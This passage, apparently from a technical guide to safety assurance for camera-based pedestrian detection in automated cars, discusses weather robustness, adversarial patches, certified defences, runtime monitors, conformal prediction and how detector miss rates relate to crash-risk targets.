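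Generated rain can look convincing. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a jury of AI models classified 93.3% of real rain images as showing rain, and the same share of clear-day images to which an image generator had added rain. A measure based on a network's features still distinguished the generated images from the real ones, because the underlying scene was still a clear day, when people would not have umbrellas up, for example.

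Spraying real water avoids the image-processing problem, but the equipment's setting is not a reliable measure of the rain it produces. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from CARISSMA, a German test facility, where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. In the paper's own experiments, two paths through the same 2.4 by 7.2 metre area corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres per hour of real rain. The paper also cites a LiDAR experiment in which the number of points on a target fell as the rain became heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting, probably because that setting used other nozzles, which produced different drops. A test report should state the rain measured along the sensor's path, including drop sizes.

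Like other synthetic images, images with artificial weather can reveal weaknesses, but showing that the miss rate in rain stays below a limit requires recordings of real rain or paired tests.

### AugMix in KI Absicherung

AugMix is a training method intended to make a network more robust. For each training image, it applies several short chains of simple changes, such as altering the contrast or reducing the number of colours. It then averages the results with random weights and blends this average with the original image.

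The training procedure then compares the network's outputs for the original and two such mixtures. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three outputs and M is their average, the penalty for disagreement is

JS = ⅓ × [KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) + KL(p₃‖M)],

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the network gives a pixel a 90% probability of belonging to a person in the original image, and 50% and 40% in the mixtures. The average is 60% and the penalty is about 0.11. If all three probabilities were equal, the penalty would be zero. That would also be true if the network were equally sure in all three cases that a real person was not there, so the procedure still needs the ordinary comparison with the labels.

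Members of KI Absicherung used AugMix to train a network that assigns a class to each pixel. Hüger describes a test on 14 corruptions that were not used in training, and reports better robustness and generalisation. Because the corruptions were new to the network, the result is stronger evidence that it can handle unexpected conditions. But a developer who needs a low miss rate in rain should also train on rain, even though benchmark rules would forbid this, and then test on different recordings of real rain.

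### Small worst-case changes to pixels

An adversarial example is an image that an algorithm has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network fail. A claim of stability sets a limit ε on the change to each pixel value, for example 2 of the 255 brightness steps. The claim holds for an image of a pedestrian if the detector still reports the pedestrian under every combination of changes within that limit.

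An image of 1,280 × 720 pixels has about 2.8 million colour values, and with ε = 2 most of them can take five levels. Nobody can test all the combinations, so an attack algorithm searches for one that makes the detector fail. Finding one refutes the claim for that image, but if the search fails, a better algorithm might still succeed.

Using such an attack on a car would require altering the digital image between the camera and the network. An attacker with that access could probably also delete the detector's boxes, so the main protection is the security of the vehicle's computers. Random sensor noise is very unlikely to produce the worst combination of pixel changes. For an assurance case, small worst-case changes matter mostly as a sign of how sharply the network's output can change.

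KI Absicherung's Wiener filter was computed in advance to suppress traces that several attacks have in common. An attacker who knows the filter can mount an adaptive attack, which includes the filter in the search for changes that survive it. A test using only the original attacks can support the claim that the filter stops attackers who don't know about it, but a security argument can't assume that attackers lack this knowledge.

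### Printed patches that hide a person

Researchers have printed adversarial patterns on sheets of paper and T-shirts to hide people from detectors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) also describes a translucent patch on a camera lens, which made a driving system fail to detect a traffic sign.

An adversarial patch that fools a detector in a digital image often fails once someone prints and wears it. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DePatch*, found that with earlier patches, physical changes to one small part could make the whole patch ineffective. A high success rate in digital tests is therefore weak evidence of a danger on the road.

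More recent patches have worked in physical tests, mostly at short range. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore an A4 sheet on the chest while a car with a camera approached. The YOLOv4-tiny detector reliably detected the pedestrian when the sheet was blank, but when it carried the adversarial pattern, the detector missed the pedestrian continuously from 4 metres away until the car arrived, for more than two seconds. The car therefore averaged less than 7 km/h over that distance. A car travelling at 30 km/h has to detect a pedestrian about 22 metres away, so it should already be braking by the time a failure begins at 4 metres. The result is more worrying for a car that is pulling away or parking.

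*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested printed patches on volunteers at several angles and distances. The patches hid the volunteers from the detectors and worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, much shorter than the braking distance of a car in traffic.

Distance matters partly because a patch covers fewer pixels when it is further away. With the 60-degree camera assumed in earlier examples, an A4 sheet measures about 58 × 82 pixels at 4 metres but only 11 × 15 at 22 metres, which is too few to show much of a fine pattern. A pattern covering a whole jacket or a banner would remain visible from further away, so these tests do not rule out an attack at braking distance.

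### From a fooled detector to a car that fails to stop

A driving system combines detections over time, so hiding an object in some frames may have no effect on the car. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with patches on stop signs. They filmed printed signs from 45 to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance ranges. They then reproduced these detection rates in a simulator with a tracker, a planner from the Apollo driving system and a controller from OpenPilot, a driver assistance system.

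The most effective patch had a 71% success rate against its detector, but no patch made the simulated car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. In one case, that distance was about 15 metres, and the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames from 15 to 20 metres away.

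The 71% attack success rate is misleading because it is the average miss rate over all nine ranges, and the detector, YOLOv2, found no signs beyond 20 metres even without a patch. By the same calculation, an ordinary stop sign has an "attack success rate" of 66%, so the patch added only about 5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that success against a detector does not translate directly into danger, but it doesn't show that tracking is a reliable defence. The simulation dropped detections independently at random, so a miss rate of 10% would produce five consecutive misses only once in 100,000 attempts. Real misses cluster, as in the test with the A4 sheet, and a cluster can make a tracker lose an object. Wang and colleagues also designed an attack that accounted for the car's braking and tracking, and it raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points.

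Attackers can also target the tracker or a second sensor. *PapMOT* (2025) presents a physical attack on software that tracks several objects. The attack has been tested in scenes with pedestrians but not yet in driving. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) targets both ordinary and infrared cameras with one patch. A second sensor is therefore most useful if it measures something the patch can't change, such as the distance to a solid object. Neither the stop-sign study nor the test with the A4 sheet used a commercial car with its full set of sensors, so they don't show how such a car would react.

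### What a certified defence covers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, though that limit can be surprisingly small.

Randomised smoothing, a common method for image classifiers, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added to each and takes the most frequent answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and this answer has a probability of at least p, no change to the image shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function.

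With colour values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a length of √3, or 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover it. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over a 1,280 × 720 image alters each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. More noise would raise the limit but make distant pedestrians harder to find.

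Masking suits printed patches better. The system makes many copies of the image, covers a different area in each, and keeps every pedestrian the detector finds in any copy. Suppose that, for every possible position of the patch, at least one mask covers it completely and the detector still finds the person in that copy. Then no pattern of that size can hide the person, because the mask removes the pattern from that copy. Keeping detections from every copy also keeps the false ones, so the car may brake unnecessarily more often.

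If such a certificate covers one patch of up to 1% of the image, an A4 sheet seen by the assumed camera stays below the limit beyond about 3 metres. A pattern measuring 60 by 70 centimetres across the front of a jacket exceeds it within about 7.5 metres. A mask large enough to cover the jacket may also leave too little of the person to detect, and the proof then fails for that image.

The proof applies to individual images, so a developer still needs to test how often it holds on the road. If the certificate holds in 300 independent encounters, the 3/n rule supports the claim that it would hold in at least 99% of similar ones. For patches within the stated size, this is much stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks.

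### Safety claim or security claim?

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a deliberate attack on a working detector belongs in a security argument. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes an assessment of how feasible an attack is, based for example on the time, expertise and equipment it requires. Feasibility suits attacks better than an estimate of how often they occur, because the number of attackers can jump as soon as someone publishes a pattern that works.

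The boundary is less clear for printed clothing. Someone might buy a shirt for its pattern without knowing that it confuses detectors. They are an ordinary pedestrian, and the car's failure to detect them is a functional insufficiency. An ODD cannot sensibly restrict what pedestrians wear, so the safety argument has to cover unusual patterns even if the security argument covers attackers.

Nobody knows how many people will wear clothing printed with adversarial patterns. If a detector misses every wearer, one wearer per thousand pedestrians is enough to use up a limit of one miss in a thousand. Assuming that there are no wearers would only hide this problem. It would be better to keep the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians separate and add a conditional claim, such as "if the camera misses a person because of a printed pattern, the car still stops". This claim doesn't require an estimate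 of how many people wear the patterns, and tests of the whole car can support it.

For attacks that require access to the car's computers, the safety argument can cite the security argument and state its conclusion as an assumption. A reviewer should then check that the security engineers have assessed manipulated camera images, since each team could easily believe the other had done so.

### A robustness goal that evidence could discharge

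The example argument for emergency braking covers only dry streets. A developer who wants to extend it to light rain and fog could add these nodes, with invented figures:

- G7, a goal: "In each condition listed in C3, the detector misses at most 0.5% of labelled pedestrians in the braking zone."
- C3, a context attached to G7: daylight, speeds up to 30 km/h, a braking zone of 30 metres to allow for wet roads, and one of three corruptions at a time. These are rain of up to 5 millimetres per hour, divided into three levels, fog with a visibility of at least 150 metres, and blur of up to 2 pixels from camera vibration.
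- S2, the strategy under G7: argument over each corruption and level.
- Sn3, a solution under S2: tests in real rain and fog of measured intensity, with 600 independent encounters and no miss at each level.
- Sn4, a solution under S2: a test on 600 encounters from real recordings with blur added by software, also without a miss.
- A3, an assumption attached to S2: "Software blur affects the detector as camera vibration does."

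G7 permits a loss of 0.4 percentage points, whereas the limit for dry streets is 0.1%. The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle have to justify this loss, perhaps by making the car drive more slowly in rain. The car must also recognise when the rain exceeds 5 millimetres per hour.

The tests require 3,000 encounters in total, which is feasible. They could discharge the part of G7 about rain and fog if the encounters at each level represent the streets in the ODD. They would discharge the part about blur only under assumption A3, until someone tests the detector with a vibrating camera.

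No evidence could establish the goal "The detector is robust to adverse weather, sensor faults and adversarial attacks." It sets no limit on the weather, the faults or the attacker, and doesn't specify how many pedestrians the detector may miss. A tester could always find heavier snow, and one adversarial pattern that fooled the detector would refute the claim about attacks.

The assurance case needs a separate goal for printed patterns, such as "The car stops for a dummy wearing any pattern listed in C4, at speeds of 10 to 30 km/h." C4 would list published patterns in specified sizes, from an A4 sheet to a full jacket. Track tests could show that the car meets this goal, but each newly published pattern would be a defeater for any wider claim until the developer had tested it.

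## Uncertainty estimates and detection of unfamiliar inputs

Tests can bound a detector's miss rate in listed conditions, but no list covers everything a car will encounter. A developer can therefore accept that the detector will sometimes fail and argue that the car will notice and react safely. This argument relies on a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the detector and raises an alarm when the output seems unreliable. In the emergency braking example, the argument could have these nodes, with invented figures:

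- G8, a goal: "The car responds safely to at least 90% of the detector's misses in the braking zone."
- G9, a goal under G8: "The monitor flags at least 90% of these misses."
- G10, a goal under G8: "Each of these alarms comes early enough for the car to respond."
- G11, a goal under G8: "The monitor raises at most one false alarm in ten hours of driving."
- G12, a goal under G8: "The car has a safe response to an alarm."

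### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the monitor flags 90% of those misses. Then 1% × 10% = 0.1% of pedestrians are missed without an alarm, a tenfold reduction.

If the monitor also raises a false alarm on 2% of frames, then at 10 frames per second (36,000 per hour) it raises 720 false alarms per hour, or one every five seconds. To meet G11, it could raise a false alarm on only 1 frame in 360,000. Under Krook and colleagues' assumption of one incident with a pedestrian per 100 hours, the detector would miss someone in such an incident only once in 10,000 hours, while the monitor would raise 7.2 million false alarms over the same period.

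The car could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to 0.02³ × 36,000, or about 0.3 per hour. But false alarms tend to cluster, just as misses do. If they came in runs of ten frames, all 72 runs per hour would still trigger a reaction. Waiting for two more frames also delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 1.7 metres.

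If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and a monitor flags 90% of those misses, 0.1% of pedestrians remain without an alarm. This calculation is correct only if the 90% was measured on the detector's actual misses. Engineers might instead have measured it on images with fog or a dirty lens, whether or not the detector missed anyone in them. A woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge may leave little trace in the detector's internal features, and a monitor that uses the same features may also fail to flag the image. If the monitor flags only 30% of the actual misses, 0.7% of pedestrians remain without an alarm. If it fails on every input on which the detector fails, the figure stays at 1% and all of the monitor's alarms are false.

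### Noise in the data and gaps in the training

A detector's output can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. In fog, for example, a person 60 metres away may look exactly like a post, and more training images would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A person in a costume may be hard to classify if nobody in the training images wore one, and adding images of people in costumes would reduce this uncertainty.

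Developers can estimate the two parts by asking several networks the same question. Suppose each network gives a probability p that a box contains a person, and the average is p̄. Then

p̄ × (1 − p̄) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p.

The first term on the right estimates the noise and the second the lack of knowledge. If all the networks give 0.5, the terms are 0.25 and 0, so the image itself is ambiguous. If half give 0.9 and half 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but the terms are 0.09 and 0.16. Most of the uncertainty then comes from disagreement between the networks, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. But networks trained on the same images can also agree on a wrong answer, and the estimated lack of knowledge is then zero.

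A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty from how much the answers of several separately trained networks vary. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout continues this while the car is driving, runs the network several times on each image and measures how much the answers vary. At 10 frames per second, the computer has 100 milliseconds per frame, so a detector that takes 30 milliseconds per run could run only three times.

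### Calibrated confidence

A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Of all the boxes with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should contain a real object. If only 60% do, the developer can fit a correction on labelled images that turns 0.8 into 0.6.

Calibrated scores let a developer derive the confidence threshold from how serious each kind of error is. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) propose choosing λ, the number of false alarms the developer would accept to avoid one miss. For a box with probability p of being real, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is λ × p if the detector drops it and 1 − p if the detector keeps it. The detector should therefore keep the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 99, it would keep every box with a probability of at least 1%.

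A detector calibrated on clear images may not stay calibrated in fog, and correcting its confidence scores does not improve its detections. Taylor and colleagues summarise one result in which recalibration reduced the calibration error on Foggy Cityscapes from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still made the box positions less accurate.

Calibration does not measure how many pedestrians a detector misses. A detector that finds only half of all pedestrians is still perfectly calibrated if it makes no false detections and gives every box a confidence of 1.

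### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled images to adjust a model's output so that a statistical guarantee holds, whatever the model is. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, apply a version of it to detectors. It can set the confidence threshold in these steps:

1. Collect n calibration images that played no part in training.
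2. For each possible threshold, calculate the loss on each image, for example the share of its pedestrians that the detector misses.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which (sum of the losses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, the permitted risk.

The expected loss on the next image is then at most α. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result on that image. With α = 0.1% and 999 calibration images, the losses must sum to zero, since (0 + 1)/1,000 is 0.1%. The 3/n rule requires about 3,000 encounters for the same limit. It is stricter because it gives 95% confidence that one specific detector meets the limit, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn.

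The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the images on the road come independently from the same distribution, though exchangeability, a weaker condition, is enough for some versions. Weather lasts for minutes or hours, so images taken close together are not independent. The guarantee also requires that some threshold keep the loss within the limit. If the network produces no box for a pedestrian even at the lowest threshold, calibration cannot add one.

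Meeting the guarantee can require accepting many false detections. To limit the risk at the confidence step to 2% on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, Andéol and colleagues had to keep an average of 19 to 26 of the DETR detector's boxes per image, depending on how they defined the loss.

In work still in progress, Taylor and colleagues tested this kind of threshold on real driving images with a far looser limit of 20% missed objects. A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night images brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. In daytime fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds met the limit with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image, while a single threshold for all four conditions missed 25% of objects in fog.

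Separate thresholds only work if the car can determine which one applies, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. Conformal prediction is still the most rigorous of these methods, and it could discharge a sub-claim about the average miss rate in one kind of weather, assuming that images from the road resemble the calibration images. However, the 20% limit is 200 times the one in the example's goal G2, and even at that limit there are too many false detections at night to use the output for braking.

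### An unfamiliar input is not the same as a wrong output

Other monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. Feature-distance methods compare the list of numbers the network computes for an image with the lists for the training images, and raise an alarm if, say, the fifth-nearest one is far away. Reconstruction methods train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress familiar images and rebuild them. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar input. The experimental braking system SMIRK uses this type of detector in its "safety cage". Reconstruction methods can miss a plain but unfamiliar surface, which is easy to rebuild, and raise false alarms on ordinary foliage, which is hard to rebuild.

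A detector may easily find a pedestrian in an unfamiliar yellow costume but miss one in an ordinary grey coat. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that developers should judge monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that a network usually gets some of its own training examples wrong, although these are familiar by definition.

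For example, suppose 2% of images are unfamiliar, and the perception model fails on 10% of these and on 1% of the familiar ones. Unfamiliar images with a failure then make up 0.2% of all images, and familiar images with a failure make up 0.98%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch only 17% of the failures (0.2/1.18). It would also raise an alarm on the 1.8% of all images that are unfamiliar but cause no failure, or about 650 times an hour at 10 frames per second.

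Experiments support this concern. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three such methods on COCO for their ability to identify images where the YOLOv8 detector had missed a person. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 50%, and the three methods scored 52.5% to 54.3%. On sketches, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual images, two of them averaged 66% and 69%. Unfamiliarity is thus a better sign of failure when images differ drastically from the training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) similarly describes unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for errors at best.

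Tests on unfamiliar objects in driving scenes also have gaps. According to *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), two common benchmarks score only the road area and discard predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. A box 30 centimetres across, seen from 50 metres by the 60-degree camera assumed in earlier examples, covers about 44 pixels, so these benchmarks would discard a correct detection of it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) finds relatively little research on detecting unfamiliar objects with LiDAR and no dedicated benchmark.

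### A missed pedestrian has no box

Most uncertainty methods score each bounding box the detector outputs, so they produce no score for a pedestrian the detector misses. Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble can reveal a pedestrian whom only some of them detect, but not one whom they all miss.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) shows how this problem distorts published results. In a standard benchmark for unfamiliar objects, a detector trained on driving images produced no box for 59% of the images in one set. The usual scores cover only the boxes that exist, so they leave these images out. In a corrected benchmark, the methods found about 14% of unknown objects that resembled known ones, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs. For detectors trained on driving images, the unknown objects were the least similar to known ones, and the methods found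 only 3% to 9% of them.

A monitor that judges the whole frame does not need a bounding box. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a LiDAR detector by calculating five simple statistics, such as the mean and maximum, for each channel of the detector's inner layers. A small network uses these statistics from four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide. The detector missed at least one in 15% of the nuScenes test frames.

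The best version reached an AUROC of 70.4%, compared with 68.6% for a single-frame version. The detector's own highest confidence score did worse than guessing, at 43.6%, probably because frames with many objects contain both more misses and more high scores. The last column of the table restates the false alarm rates for a detector running at 10 frames per second.

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | False alarms among the other frames | False alarms per second |
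|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 50.2% | 5.0 |
| 90% | 64.2% | 6.4 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 7.6 |

These rates are far too poor for triggering the brakes, and Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor only as an additional signal that takes little computation. A frame-level alarm also would not locate the missed person.

Zimmermann and colleagues got much better results with a monitor trained specifically to predict missed people. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm if they do not fit together. On COCO, its AUROC was 92.9%. When the monitor raised false alarms on 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, the miss rate fell from 35.7% for all images to 15.5% for the images it accepted.

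This is a large improvement, and it suggests that a second source of knowledge helps. But 5% would still mean up to 1,800 false alarms an hour at 10 frames per second. In bad weather, where a car needs the monitor most, the miss rate fell only from 33.9% to 28.6%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% of people found on both ordinary and unusual images, but its results for the unusual images average 34.2%. The monitor also has to run DINO on every image it checks, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet studied the delay this causes.

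### Checking the output over time

A much simpler monitor checks whether the detector's output is plausible from one frame to the next. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule that a pedestrian within 30 metres must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames, and automatically generated a monitor from it. The monitor flagged 29 of 31 failures in 100 difficult scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, glare made the detector miss a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared from the detector's output.

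The monitor's detection of 29 out of 31 failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and Wang defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks. The test therefore shows mainly that the monitor implements its rule. The monitor can't raise an alarm for a pedestrian whom the detector never found. In the two failures that it missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must not receive the label "statue", but the car could check this rule only if it could already tell who is a true pedestrian.

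The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which puts an upper bound of 3.6% per scenario on its false-alarm rate. If each scenario lasted a minute, that bound would allow about two false alarms an hour. The monitor is still far better than the frame-level monitors. A rule of this kind is well suited to catching the sudden loss of a known pedestrian.

Tracking can also bridge short gaps by predicting where a person has moved since the last detection, but this delays the alarm if the gap is long. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 10 frames per second, a monitor that waited for the tracker to lose the car would have less than half a second to respond.

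### Comparison with a second sensor

Unlike an uncertainty estimate, LiDAR and radar can locate the missed person, so the car can brake for a particular obstacle. Radar also works in fog and darkness, although pedestrians reflect it less strongly than cars do.

If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians and a LiDAR detector independently misses 2%, both miss the same pedestrian 0.02% of the time. If those misses include 0.2% of pedestrians hidden from both sensors by parked vans, and the remaining misses are independent, the joint miss rate is about 0.21%, roughly ten times as high. As with a monitor, the benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both fail on the same person, so developers have to measure the joint miss rate.

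The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian, it also brakes for each sensor's false detections. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses about 3% of pedestrians when the sensors' misses are independent, which is more than either sensor misses alone. A second sensor also helps only if the rest of the software handles its detections properly, which Uber's software did not do in the Tempe crash.

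In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) use a camera and a LiDAR to monitor each other. Their monitor calculates a zone around the car from its speed and steering angle, and raises an alarm if the two sensors' detectors report different objects in that zone. It can reveal a pedestrian whom one detector missed, but not one whom both missed. They tested the method only qualitatively, with a model car in a laboratory, so the experiment provides no miss rate or false alarm rate for an assurance case.

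### What the car can do after an alarm

Yang and Wang list three kinds of reaction: the car can stop, switch to a backup system, or continue more cautiously by slowing down and leaving a larger gap to the vehicle ahead. Stopping is the obvious choice at low speed, but Aslam and colleagues point out that a safe state may not be immediately available to a car driving fast on a motorway. A car without a human driver also has nobody to take over.

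A mild reaction makes false alarms more tolerable but prevents fewer crashes. Slowing down gives the detector more time to find the person, but this helps little if it keeps missing them. In a car with a human driver, the system could sound a warning. At 30 km/h, however, the car would reach a pedestrian 22 metres away in only 2.6 seconds. The driver would also soon ignore false warnings that came every five seconds.

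### Which sub-claims evidence could discharge

| Sub-claim | Evidence that would be enough | Status |
|---|---|---|
| G9: flags 90% of misses | About 30 independent misses, all flagged | Open: the published frame-level monitors reach such rates only with constant false alarms |
| G10: flags them in time | Running time on the car's computer, and the distance to the pedestrian at each alarm | Running time can be discharged, the rest is open because it depends on G9 |
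| G11: at most one false alarm in ten hours | 30 hours of representative driving without a false alarm | Can be discharged, but only at the same alarm threshold as G9 |
| G12: a safe response exists | Track tests and an analysis of the traffic behind the car | Can be discharged for slowing down or stopping at low speed, open for motorways |

G11 and G12 are the easiest to support, and even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy G11. G9 is difficult because, at a miss rate of 1%, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters to collect 30 misses. If the monitor flags all 30, the 3,000 encounters contain no unflagged miss, and the 3/n rule directly supports the 0.1% limit. A good monitor can therefore make a mediocre detector acceptable, but it does not reduce the amount of testing.

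A developer would do better to replace G9 with narrower goals, such as "The monitor raises an alarm within three frames if a tracked pedestrian vanishes from the output while still in the braking zone" or "The monitor raises an alarm if dirt covers more than a fifth of the lens." Track tests could show that both goals are met. For pedestrians the camera never detects, a second sensor with a measured joint miss rate is a more promising safeguard than any uncertainty estimate tested so far.

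## From detector errors to the risk of a crash

An assurance case needs an argument that connects a detector's miss rate, which measures errors in images, to the limit for the whole car, which is expressed in crashes or injuries. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not specify such an argument. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the supplier Denso therefore proposed a template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), and BMW's engineers and their partners developed SIFAD (Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving).

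### Why a miss rate per image says little about crashes

Most misses are harmless because nobody is in the car's path. Krook and colleagues assume one incident with a pedestrian per 100 hours, so a detector running at 10 frames per second processes 3.6 million frames between incidents.

When someone is in the path, the number of frames the detector can afford to miss depends on the car's speed and on how early the person comes into view. Suppose the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared:

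| Speed | Person comes into view at | Distance needed to stop | Frames the detector can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 22 metres | 9.1 metres | 15 |
| 30 km/h | 10 metres | 9.1 metres | 1 |
| 50 km/h | 22 metres | 20.7 metres | 0 |

The risk of a crash also depends on whether the misses come in a row. If two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and one misses at random, that detector will practically never miss 16 frames in a row. If the other has a 90% chance of missing again after each miss, the probability of 16 misses in a row is 5% × 0.9¹⁵, or about 1%. In the first row of the table, the second detector would cause a crash in roughly one encounter in a hundred, and the first almost never.

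A tracker bridges short gaps between detections, but it cannot follow an object that the detector has never found. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports eight collisions in 1,200 simulated drives with the Apollo driving system. This is not a crash rate for ordinary driving, because the method searches for difficult scenes. In one collision, the car hit a pedestrian half a second after detecting them. In another, it turned left into a deer that it had failed to detect throughout the turn. Both of these collisions came from long runs of missed detections.

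### What counts as safe enough for the whole vehicle

Engineers often define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which leaves open how much risk is reasonable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for deciding this under ISO 21448:

- **GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good": the new system is at least as safe overall as what it replaces.
- **Positive risk balance:** the gain in safety outweighs any new risks.
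- **ALARP**, "as low as reasonably practicable": the developer keeps reducing the risk until further measures would be out of proportion to their benefit.
- **MEM**, "minimum endogenous mortality": the system adds only a small fraction to the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

Werling and colleagues use MEM to calculate a rate of one death per 40 million hours of driving. They take a twentieth of 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and assume 400 hours of driving a year.

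The safety criterion for BMW's system is positive risk balance, which means that the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by a chosen safety factor. This applies at each of three levels of injury: light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. Crashes that other people cause and the system cannot prevent do not count. In an invented example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, so the system's limit is 0.15 per million hours before the safety factor is applied.

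This criterion depends on where the car drives. Germany had 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres in 2019, but only 1.1 on motorways, so a system restricted to motorways must meet a per-kilometre limit almost four times as strict. An average can also hide an increase in risk for one group. A system that saved ten car occupants but killed five more pedestrians would still have a positive balance. An assurance case for pedestrian detection should therefore set a separate limit for pedestrians, as Krook and colleagues do.

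### The mileage needed for a direct test

The most direct way to show that the finished car is safe enough would be to drive it until the statistics prove it. Germany has one road death per 250 million kilometres driven. At that rate, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, a car would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

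Gottschalk and colleagues consider this target too low. They assume that people expect an automated car to be at least ten times as safe as a human driver, and that perception may account for at most half of the permitted risk. These assumptions raise the required distance from 750 million to 15 billion kilometres, which a thousand cars driving ten hours a day at 50 km/h would need 82 years to cover. Labelling one frame every ten metres would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Gottschalk and colleagues admit that they chose the safety factors without deeper justification, but even the original distance would take the same fleet four years.

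Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 100. The thousand cars could then collect that data in ten months, provided the software stayed the same. A large company could do this, but only after building the fleet and finding a safe way to operate it. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "approval trap".

Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed if the subsystems' errors are independent. Under Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, two independent subsystems, each able to detect other road users on its own, would each need only about 260,000 kilometres of testing instead of 15 billion.

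Their experiments suggest that independence is hard to achieve. They trained networks to classify letters, small photographs and three-dimensional digits, and varied the training data, the architecture and the initial weights. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians and their errors are independent, they both miss the same person 0.01% of the time. At a correlation of 0.60, this rises to 0.6%, and the second detector catches fewer than half of the pedestrians the first one misses.

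One training procedure reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Showing each network the digits from a different direction, as a simple substitute for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. These are small academic tasks, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, so camera and radar errors may be less correlated.

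### How ISCaP gets from a crash to a frame

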